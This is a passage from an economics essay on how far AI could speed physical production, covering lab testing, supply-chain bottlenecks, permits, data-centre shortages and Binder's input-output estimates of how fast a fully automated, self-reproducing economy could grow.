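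A good score in simulation may also fail to carry over to the laboratory. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that, for this reason, tests run only on a computer were often of limited value when the company was developing a model for designing proteins. Faster simulation can also increase the demand for experiments. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude sped up more than 30 models of biological molecules about fourfold in just under four weeks. At the same time, Anthropic announced a protein-design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs.

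Protein design provides some of the best evidence that AI can choose better candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, describes tests in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. Specialists have historically needed weeks or months for each target. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35 percent of its designs bound. It used existing protein-design programs and could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target.

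Such rates greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If each design has an independent 1 percent chance of binding, a laboratory must test 299 designs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one binder. At 22 percent it must test 13, and at 35 percent only seven. But a standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so the laboratory could test either number in a single round. Beyond a certain point, a higher success rate saves materials more than time. A binder is also only an early step towards a drug, which has to be safe and effective in cells, animals and people.

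Robots could also reduce the number of rounds by running many tests at once. If a material fails above some temperature and there are a thousand possible settings to check, testing one at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten rounds. A laboratory that can test 31 settings at once needs only two, and one that can test 999 at once needs only one. Parallel testing uses more material to save time, which is worthwhile if robots make each test cheap.

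AI systems have begun to take part in laboratory work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes an OpenAI demonstration that could lead to a larger role for AI in experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, software would choose the next experiments and robots would carry them out day and night. This would help most with short, repetitive tests on small samples, and much less with tests of a full-size engine that someone has to assemble by hand.

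Needing less physical work could bring a large gain. The table starts from the laboratory field in Jones's model that spends 40 percent of its budget on physical work. In the table, equipment that AI can't improve is left out, and AI does everything else at a sixteenth of the cost.

| Further change | Gain in research output |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 times |
| AI costs half as much | 3.9 times |
| Each discovery needs half as much physical work | 5.3 times |
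| Each discovery needs a tenth as much physical work | 13 times |

Halving the physical work in such a field helps considerably more than halving the cost of AI. A tenfold reduction in physical work would bring the gain close to the one for computer science, whether the reduction came from better predictions or cheaper robotic tests.

Reductions of that size seem plausible in early research, where scientists screen many similar candidates and can discard most of them without harm. Late-stage tests are harder to replace because they are meant to find problems the designers did not predict. A simulation that leaves out a form of corrosion will not reveal it, however carefully an AI system chooses the conditions. Regulators could accept simulations in place of some tests, but they would first need many cases in which the simulation and the physical test agreed. Collecting those cases requires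 running the slow tests the simulation is meant to replace.

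## Relieving bottlenecks in supply chains, construction and existing factories

A company with a tested design still has to get materials, find a factory with free machines and often put up new buildings. Any of these steps can be the bottleneck that limits output. AI does little to raise output unless it speeds up that step.

Take a production line with three stations. The first can handle 100 units an hour, the second 60 and the third 90. Every unit has to pass through all three, so the line produces 60 an hour.

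| Change to the line | Output per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| First station doubled to 200 | 60 |
| Second station raised to 90 | 90 |
| Second station raised to 120 | 90 |
| Second and third stations raised to 120 | 100 |
| All three stations at 120 | 120 |

Suppose the first station on a production line can process 100 units an hour, the second 60 and the third 90. Doubling the first station's capacity only makes unfinished units pile up faster in front of the second. Raising the second station's capacity to 90 increases output by half, but the second and third stations then both limit the line, and improving only one of them doesn't raise output. Going beyond 100 units an hour requires improving the first station as well, so each further gain takes improvements in more places.

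Real supply chains are more flexible than this, because a factory can often switch suppliers or redesign a product around a scarce part. But bottlenecks still limit much office work. In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) give them as one reason why experiments find large gains from AI on single tasks while productivity trends in whole sectors have hardly changed. A 10 percent improvement on one task need not raise a firm's output by 10 percent if the bottleneck is elsewhere.

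AI can relieve a bottleneck by getting more out of existing equipment or by helping a company add equipment sooner. The first is usually cheaper and quicker, but every machine has a maximum output.

### Getting more out of existing equipment

Suppose the second station averages 60 units an hour because it is broken a tenth of the time. If AI predicts half of the breakdowns early enough for mechanics to prevent them, the average rises to about 63.3, and the whole line produces 5.6 percent more. Using the same maintenance system on the first station would not increase the line's output.

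Where quality control happens on the line also matters. If a tenth of the units are already faulty when they reach the second station, only 54 of the 60 it handles each hour are good. A camera that removes faulty units before that station raises good output by 11 percent, to 60, without a new machine. A camera at the end of the line would keep faulty units from customers but leave good output at 54.

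Scheduling software can save time at a bottleneck by grouping similar orders, so that workers change tools less often. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres produces a similar gain.

Some of the most carefully measured gains come from online shops, where software decides how much stock to order. It must keep products available without tying up too much money and warehouse space. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that makes these decisions for Tmall, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The network sets a target level of stock for each product in each warehouse, and the system orders the difference between the target and what is already there or on its way. This rule comes from older inventory theory and discourages mistakes such as placing a large order for a full warehouse.

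In July 2024, Alibaba tried the system on a tenth of its imported products. Their average time in stock fell by 9.5 days relative to the other nine tenths, and they ran out slightly less often. But Alibaba had picked products with problematic inventories, some of which might have recovered anyway. In April 2025 it extended the system to all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones. That left no good comparison group, so Alibaba simulated what the old system would have done under the same conditions. By that comparison, the new system cut time in stock by only one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, and did not noticeably change how often they ran out.

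Alibaba estimates that the change led to a one-time reduction in inventory of 350 million yuan, or 7 percent, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

A test at JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, also showed a smaller benefit after adjustment. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that an AI model controlled orders for 331 snack products for 30 days in September 2025. Managers chose the products, and the researchers matched them with similar ones that stayed on the old system. The cost of holding stock was 30 percent lower in the AI group. But compared with September of the previous year, this cost had risen by 3.7 percent in the AI group and 22 percent in the other. This implies a saving of about 15 percent, half the headline figure.

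In both studies, several researchers work for the retailers, and neither study assigned products at random. The gains don't show that any factory produced more. Smaller stocks free up money and warehouse space, which raises output only if money or space was scarce.

The benefits of AI may spread along a supply chain. UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI* (2025) describes a working paper which found that manufacturers' use of AI also made their suppliers more efficient, even suppliers that used no AI themselves. Steadier orders could be one reason. Small changes in what customers buy often cause large swings in orders further up the chain (the bullwhip effect), so suppliers need spare stock or capacity. Calmon and Calmon found that recent models such as GPT-5 could overcome this effect in the Beer Distribution Game, a simulation that business schools use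 for teaching. The results depended on the choice of model and the instructions and data it received, and much more can go wrong in a real supply chain.

### What happened in American factories

Evidence from whole factories is less encouraging, at least for the first few years. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 and performance data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in the paper's index of AI use was associated with 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity.

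A second method, meant to separate cause from correlation, gave an estimated loss of about 44 percent. That figure applies to factories on the margin of adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it representative of well-prepared ones. Stocks of half-finished goods rose, whereas stocks at Alibaba and JD.com fell. At older factories, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well before.

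Early adopters that survived grew faster on average in later years. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. This comparison overstates the gains from early adoption because it excludes factories that closed.

These surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do in a factory. The costs of reorganising a factory have probably changed less. They also affect the many factories that have yet to start using AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8 percent of US plants reported any use of AI in 2021.

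### Adding capacity sooner

Once existing equipment is fully used, more output requires new machines, and often a new building. AI can help design them, apply for permits, order materials and plan the work on site. Much of this is paperwork, which current models handle well.

Permits are a promising target because the waits are long. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst (2026) found a median of 280 days to issue a building permit in San Francisco and 185 in Seattle. Many applications go back and forth because they are incomplete, which software can check before an official sees them.

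Business Report's *Cities are turning to AI to speed the housing permit process* reports that after Honolulu began using a program called CivCheck, the average number of review rounds for buildings with one or two homes fell from 3.4 to 1.4, and average applicant processing time fell from 73 days to 32.5. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in staff or in the number of applications could account for part of the improvement.

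Seattle's results are less certain. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that CivCheck cut the average days for intake review, the first check for completeness, by about 50 percent, and correction rounds by 35 percent. In its own evaluation, however, the city calls the expected effect a projection and recommends a further pilot, and as of June 2026 it was not ready to adopt the program fully. Intake is also only one stage. If it took 20 of the 185 days, halving it would shorten the total by about 5 percent.

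A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence than either city's figures. Díaz and Weintraub (2026) have registered one, *Experimental Evaluation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Permit Review*, which measures processing times, workflow and congestion, and compares AI's effect on stronger and weaker reviewers.

Even a large cut in permit waiting times may add few buildings. For example, a builder who finishes 100 houses a year might start getting permits 40 days earlier. If the crews were already busy all year, they will still finish 100. If they have spare time, they can bring forward 40 days of work, or about 11 houses, before returning to 100 a year. The ongoing rate rises only if slow permits had been limiting it, as when the city could process only 100 applications a year.

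Faster construction still matters for feedback loops because a factory that opens 40 days earlier starts contributing to the next round 40 days earlier, even if the country builds no more factories per year. But most of the physical work remains. An AI system can detect in a drawing that a pipe runs through a beam, which saves an expensive correction later, but someone still has to lay the pipe and wait for the concrete to harden.

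### Shortages in the data-centre boom

Data centres are a good test of how quickly money can remove a bottleneck, because their owners have a lot to spend. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, reports that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025. According to PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (2026), investment in data centres was likely to exceed $700 billion in 2026.

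Supply has not kept up with demand. Federal Reserve staff find that prices have climbed for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, add that these prices may rise further as demand outstrips production capacity. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, finds that AI's effect on prices is most visible in producer prices, because businesses do most of the investing. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, recent earnings reports suggest that demand from data centres has begun to reach chip producers beyond those that make the most advanced AI processors. Small buyers are also paying more. Bloomberg's *AI Boom Stokes Inflation With Memory Chips at ‘Insane’ Prices* (2026) quotes a computer dealer in Baltimore whose $100 memory chips cost $300 six months later.

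Because of such increases, spending grows faster than capacity. If chip prices rise by 25 percent, for example, a company that spends 50 percent more gets only 20 percent more chips. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the number of chips grows as fast as spending on them, so during a shortage the loop from output to compute is weaker than in the model until new factories open. High prices encourage chipmakers to build those factories, but building them takes years.

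The bottleneck also changes during a project. As the FRED Blog explains, developers first pay for land, buildings, cooling and power connections, and order most of the electronics later. This may be why semiconductor prices hardly changed early in the boom. Soto and colleagues think high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, is now becoming a binding constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix, which dominate its production, also make about 70 percent of the world's ordinary working memory, which leaves few other companies that could make up a shortage.

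A large data centre needs transformers, switchgear and a grid connection, and the wait for these can last years. Before connecting a new site, the grid operator studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, then builds whatever is missing. AI could speed up the study considerably, but if the region needs another substation, the developer still has to wait for it to be built.

| Shortage | What AI could shorten | What takes new plants or construction |
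|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Completeness checks and correction rounds | Usually nothing |
| Grid connections | Applications and studies of the network | Power lines and substations |
| Transformers | Design, ordering and production schedules | More factory space and winding machines |
| Memory chips | Fault-finding in existing factories | New factories and the machines to fill them |
| Electricity | Forecasts of demand and better use of existing lines | New power stations |

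Better fault-finding could noticeably increase the output of memory chips. If a factory discards 20 percent of its chips and AI halves that share, output rises by 12.5 percent without new machines. But the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If demand for memory grew at that rate, it would absorb the extra output in about five weeks.

### A tenfold gain from AI-directed workers

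In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect far larger gains from existing equipment once AI with the reasoning ability of top human experts is plentiful, even without robots that can replace manual workers. People would do the physical work, directed by AI. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, a figure they get by multiplying three factors.

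| Change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers perform as well as the best do now | 2 | Differences between workers in the same job |
| Firms run as well as the best do now | 3 | Differences in productivity between firms |
| More people do physical work | 2 | People whose office jobs AI takes over change occupation |

The factors multiply to 12, which they round down to about ten.

For the first factor, Davidson and Hadshar draw on a study of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker one standard deviation above the average produces 1.2 times the average. At three standard deviations, which about one worker in 740 reaches if performance is normally distributed, output is 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9, so a factor of 2 is slightly above both.

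David Manheim objects that a few workers may be far better than a normal distribution allows, in which case the estimate is too low. Davidson and Hadshar themselves cite a study in which someone three standard deviations above the median performs at 25 times the median, measured in dollars. That figure is more plausible for a sales manager than for an assembly-line worker, because the speed of the line limits how much the worker can produce. It's also unclear how much of the best workers' advantage AI could pass on to others. AI could tell a welder where to weld and in what order, but the welder would still need practice to develop a steady hand.

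The second factor comes from three papers on differences between firms, which imply that a firm two standard deviations more productive would produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations instead of three because AI can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment. This factor probably overlaps with the first, since good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. Some of the difference between firms may also reflect prices. If a study measures output by sales, a firm with a strong brand looks more productive than one that makes the same shoes and sells them for less.

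Doubling the number of workers would double output only if they had enough machines. In the standard production function with capital's weight at one third, doubling labour with the same machines raises output by about 59%. A factory that runs one shift could gain more than this by adding a night shift. Steelworks and many chemical plants already run around the clock, so extra workers there would add much less.

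If the factor for extra workers is 1.59 instead of 2, the total is 4.3 with the lower estimates of the other two factors and 11.2 with the higher ones. A tenfold gain is near the top of the range that these studies support, though fat tails in worker performance could raise that range. Even a 4.3-fold gain would be a very large change for a world economy that has grown by about 3 percent a year.

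The multiplication also ignores the possibility that output could grow faster in some industries than in the ones that supply them. If car plants could produce ten times as much but steelworks only twice as much, carmakers would run out of steel well before their output rose tenfold, unless they switched to products that need less of it. Davidson and Hadshar expect resource limits to matter less than this suggests, because people have historically got around them with substitutes, better mining and more efficient use. But those solutions have usually taken time and new equipment, and the tenfold estimate is meant to describe what is possible before much new equipment arrives.

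### One-time gains and lasting growth

A tenfold rise in output would be a one-time gain, because the method would stop raising output once every worker and firm performed as well as the best do now. Output would grow 26 percent a year if the rise took ten years, which is close to Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and 12 percent a year if it took twenty. In either case, growth would then fall back to whatever rate other causes supported.

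Smaller gains also raise growth only temporarily. If better scheduling, maintenance and permits raise output by 20 percent over ten years, annual growth is about 1.8 percentage points higher during that period. An economy that would have grown by 2 percent a year grows by nearly 4 percent instead. In the eleventh year growth returns to 2 percent, although output stays 20 percent higher than it would have been. Someone who looked only at the first ten years could easily mistake this for a permanent acceleration.

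Growth stays higher only if new gains keep coming. Another 20 percent gain in each following decade would leave the economy 2.5 times as large after fifty years as it would otherwise have been, compared with 1.2 times from a single gain. Inventory software is unlikely to provide repeated gains, because stock can't fall below zero. Research might, if it keeps producing better machines and materials.

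One-time gains can have lasting effects through the feedback loops. In Davidson and colleagues' model, 20 percent more output pays for 20 percent more chips. If the sum in the explosion condition is 0.5, the loops roughly double the gain, and the total amount of AI labour ends up 44 percent higher. If the sum is 0.9, it ends up about six times as high, but only after a long time. In both cases, growth returns to its old rate. If the sum is above one, growth would accelerate anyway, and a one-time gain in factories or construction makes the acceleration start sooner.

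## Machines that build more machines

Better management of existing factories brings only a one-time gain. But if robots and AI did all the work, factories could produce everything a new factory needs, including its workforce. Output could then keep growing without any new technology. This is the Y = AK case from the basic growth model, in which returns to machines do not diminish.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has used US government data to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. His essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double about once a year. The limit on growth is the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which a stock of machines and buildings can grow if all its output goes into making more of them.

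### What each industry needs from the others

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, an aluminium smelter buys electricity and ore, and an aircraft factory buys aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

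The US tables cover 398 sectors in enough detail for this purpose. For each one, Binder needs three sets of numbers, all per dollar of yearly output:

- A, the goods the sector uses up, such as the steel in a car.
- K, the stock of capital it needs, such as presses and factory buildings.
- D, the capital it has to replace each year. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4 percent.

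Together with consumption, these uses have to account for everything the economy produces. This is the material balance:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx + c

Here x lists the output of every sector, c is what people consume, and g is the growth rate. The term gKx is new capital. Watkins, in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*, also assumes that extra output takes extra capital in a fixed proportion. To find the highest possible growth rate, Binder leaves out foreign trade and sets consumption to zero.

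### An economy with only steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes two goods, steel and machines, and each machine contains half a unit of steel. A factory that produces one unit of either good per year needs one machine and a building that contains half a unit of steel. A tenth of the machines and a tenth of the buildings wear out every year.

If the economy produces S units of steel and M machines a year, its factories need S + M machines and 0.5(S + M) units of steel in their buildings. The balances for the two goods are

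M = (g + 0.1) × (S + M)

S = 0.5M + (g + 0.1) × 0.5(S + M)

The first equation shows that the last term of the second equals 0.5M. The second then becomes S = 0.5M + 0.5M = M, so the economy has to make equal amounts of steel and machines. Substituting S = M into the first equation gives g + 0.1 = 0.5, so the self-reproduction rate, g, is 0.4 a year.

| Use of one year's output | Steel | Machines |
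|---|---|---|
| Parts of new machines | 50 | 0 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 10 | 20 |
| New capital | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

An economy that made 150 units of steel and 50 machines would grow much more slowly. It would still need 200 machines in its factories, and 20 of the 50 new ones would replace worn-out machines. The remaining 30 would increase the number of machines by only 15 percent, and 100 units of steel would go unused.

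With 398 sectors, the same problem requires a computer. Without consumption, the material balance becomes (I − A − D)x = gKx, where I is the identity matrix (multiplying x by I leaves it unchanged). This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and its solution is a growth rate g and the mix of outputs x that can sustain it. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate is compatible with positive output in every sector.

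The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such an economy. His model, which QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out formally, allows several ways of making the same good. Binder at first gives each sector only one method, the sector's average in 2017.

### From free labour to a realistic growth rate

Binder finds that with free labour and factories running their present hours, output would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Because this rate compounds continuously, output would be 84 percent larger after one year and would double in 1.1 years.

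Binder adds two more sectors to account for the cost of robots and computers. A robot body costs $30,000 in the main case and, working almost all the time, replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 for an hour of human labour, it pays for itself in six weeks. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. These costs lower the rate only slightly, to 0.56.

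Running factories day and night, with realistic breaks for maintenance, raises the rate to 0.79. If every plant ran without downtime, the rate would be 1.26. Binder expects a robot economy's rate to fall between the two.

Three other effects lower the rate. As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Copper ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent now. To account for this and for the cost of replacing fossil fuels, Binder doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas fields need, which lowers the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.70.

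Construction takes time as well. Binder assumes that capital waits an average of one month before use if it is equipment and six months if it is part of a building. Since materials arrive gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. With these delays, the growth rate is 0.59 per year. Capital used elsewhere for six months would have grown by a factor of e^(0.59 × 0.5), or 1.34, so the delay adds about 34 percent to the effective cost of a building.

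Finally, people consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs present against future consumption. Growth falls to 0.32, a little over half the maximum, so the economy reinvests a little over half of what it could.

| Costs included so far | Present hours | Round the clock, with maintenance | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
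| Robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Final doubling time | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Results are similar in other industrial countries. Binder used less detailed tables to compare 18 countries, with free labour and present hours. The rate was 0.39 in Germany, 0.54 in the United States and 0.68 in France.

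The table is probably too optimistic about energy. Binder estimates that, with current technology, building the capital for an economy five times as large would take more oil than remains, so he also calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. At projected 2030 costs and before any delays or consumption, the round-the-clock rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, well below the table's 0.70. If delays and consumption lowered the solar rate in the same proportion as the table's rate, it would be about 0.2, a doubling time of more than three years. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

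The cost of robots and computing also affects growth more than one would expect from the small drop from 0.61 to 0.56. In Binder's original calculation, a tenfold increase in this cost lowers the growth rate at present hours from 0.56 to 0.33 and raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Binder nevertheless writes that even an increase of this size would not affect growth significantly.

### Getting there from today's economy

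These rates apply to an economy that already makes the mix of goods needed for maximum growth, which no economy does today. At the maximum growth rate, machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent of US output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Binder explains that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

Binder estimates the length of the transition with a simple model. Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year and sends a share s of it to a new, fully automated sector. That sector also reinvests all its own output, so its capital, K, grows according to

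dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from zero, its capital after t years is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let v be the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which takes capital of vY. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

The United States spends about 13 percent of its output on physical investment. With s at 13 percent, v at 3 and g at 0.6, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, and the second takes only 1.8 more because the automated sector is large by then. With s at 0.1 percent, the first doubling would take 12.5 years. The share invested has a limited effect because the new sector soon funds most of its own growth.

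This formula treats all investment as interchangeable, but a country can't use the output of some sectors, such as hairdressing, as machine tools. So Binder also models the transition with 71 sectors, choosing the investments that lead to the fastest growth while holding consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital.

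In this model, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years at present working hours, or after 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. Construction delays and rising consumption lengthen the round-the-clock time to between four and five years in the most plausible cases, and to nearly seven years with a one-year delay and 30 percent of output invested. The next doubling usually takes two to three years.

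The model assumes that investors redirect capital as soon as full automation is possible. Any hesitation would lengthen the transition, but the transition could also start earlier if companies had already automated much of their work. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

### Production methods for a robot workforce

The recipes of 2017 suit a world with expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder also calculates how fast an automated economy could grow if it changed those recipes without any new inventions.

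A company without employees saves the cost of offices, driver's cabs and a payroll department. AI could also bring average factories closer to the best ones. Equipment could be cheaper and less durable, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of that time.

Older production methods could also speed up self-reproduction. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the self-reproduction rate of the US economy more than halved. If robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment may be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery. For goods that have changed little, such as aluminium, Binder allows the economy to use the cheapest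 production method from five different years.

Together, these changes give a central estimate for the growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the first because, although removing offices is a safe assumption, nobody has tested how cheaply engineers could build short-lived versions of most industrial equipment. These are also maximum rates, before any output goes to consumption.

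### From robot factories to nanotechnology

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which brings a one-time tenfold gain. In the second, robots replace those workers and factories build more factories. In the third, very small machines assemble products at the atomic scale (nanotechnology).

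Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how quickly the number of robots could double at the start of the second stage. The first uses the value that US manufacturers add in a year, which is about half the value of their physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years. They reduce it to a year or less because robots can work at night and better AI would make the equipment more productive.

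For the second, they assume that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the factory that makes it, and doubling production that quickly would require building new factories in weeks. After allowing for this and for the savings from AI labour, they again estimate about a year.

Both results are close to Binder's, but they are not fully independent evidence. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they give less weight to the second method.

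They also expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper. In many industries, costs halve after every one to five doublings of production, and a robot that costs half as much can reproduce twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so this is explosive growth in the strict sense. If costs halved after every five doublings instead, infinitely many would fit into ten years.

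Physical limits would take effect first. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to make a rough estimate of the maximum speed. Because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is loose, since fruit flies don't have to make steel or computer chips. Some commenters on *The industrial explosion* argue that this estimate is too slow, because a superintelligent AI could design something that multiplies faster than anything that has evolved.

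Another reader points out that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make new ones, which takes present panels about a year. Binder calculates that with decades of engineering and panels built to last only one year, a solar grid with storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines could produce the energy used to build it in about ten days. When he includes the factories that make the grid and the time needed to build them, the whole system could double in about 16 days.

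That limit applies only to energy production, and the design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could take longer to double because their supply chains are more complicated. His calculation therefore suggests that energy production could physically double in weeks, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could.

### Robot production and prices in 2026

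Robot production is still small. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, but at the recent pace that number doubles only every eight years. Denain and Rivière doubt that the humanoid trend will last, because it starts from very low numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

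Bank of America forecasts that 90,000 humanoids will ship in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI's trend, a doubling every six months from 16,000, would give only 64,000 in 2026. After 2026, the bank's forecast grows more slowly than that trend, with shipments doubling about once a year.

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots that can do most manual work created enormous demand at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

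The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A basic humanoid needs six of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Denain and Rivière expect that strong demand could raise reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

In Binder's transition model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The fourth-year figure is roughly compatible with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years. The eighth-year figure is much harder to check, because they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Even 10 million robots that each replaced four full-time workers would do the work of only 40 million people, while billions do physical work today.

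Magnets could become scarce on the way to hundreds of millions of robots. The motors in a humanoid contain 2 to 4.5 kilograms of strong rare-earth magnets, according to Alden's *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*. Alden calculates that making 10 million robots a year would use about 12 percent of the present supply of the heavy rare earths that let magnets withstand heat. At that rate, making 100 million a year would use more than the entire supply. Manufacturers could open new mines or use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but make motors about 30 percent heavier and work less well in small joints such as fingers.

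Robot prices are closer to Binder's assumptions than robot production is. According to Fortune, the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 to produce. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size robot. But Binder assumes that $30,000 buys a machine that does the work of four people. Nobody sells such a machine yet, so present prices show mainly that the metal, motors and batteries are affordable.

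### Objections and Binder's replies

Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists dexterity, long running times, safety around people and cost among the problems manufacturers still have to solve.

Binder replies that robots have mainly lacked intelligence. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines. An AI system that could do every remote job could also control such equipment. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work, but weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply for years without breaking down, because remote control has been worth using mainly where people could not go themselves.

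Binder's calculation can partly account for unreliable robots. A $30,000 robot that does a tenth of the expected work is equivalent to one that costs $300,000. If computing also costs ten times as much, the economy still doubles in 2.1 years at present working hours, before the other costs are included. A task that robots can't do at all is a more serious problem.

The fixed recipes could make the estimate too high as well as too low. Binder measures capital at its depreciated value. If a ten-year-old press has lost half its value but stamps as many parts as a new one, a new press costs twice as much per part as the old one's depreciated value. An economy that grew mainly by buying new equipment would then need more capital, and would grow more slowly, than Binder calculates. The outdated methods make the estimate too low, however, and Binder considers it conservative overall.

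Another difficulty is that the tables record dollars instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Binder thinks they are detailed enough to track physical quantities closely, and Leontief's steel forecast supports this. But Leontief forecast only five years ahead, in an economy that still depended on human workers. Binder's calculation increases machinery's share of output sixteenfold, and prices would change greatly during that shift. Dollar totals can also hide a shortage of one essential product within a large sector.

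Advanced chips are the most likely example. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader doubts that more money can quickly expand such a complex industry with long lead times. Binder, who says he hasn't investigated the question in detail, answers that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip sector can compensate for long lead times. His answer is more convincing for the long-run growth rate than for the transition, when chipmakers would have to expand from their present size. Huawei's shortage of advanced chips despite plentiful electricity suggests that this expansion could take years.

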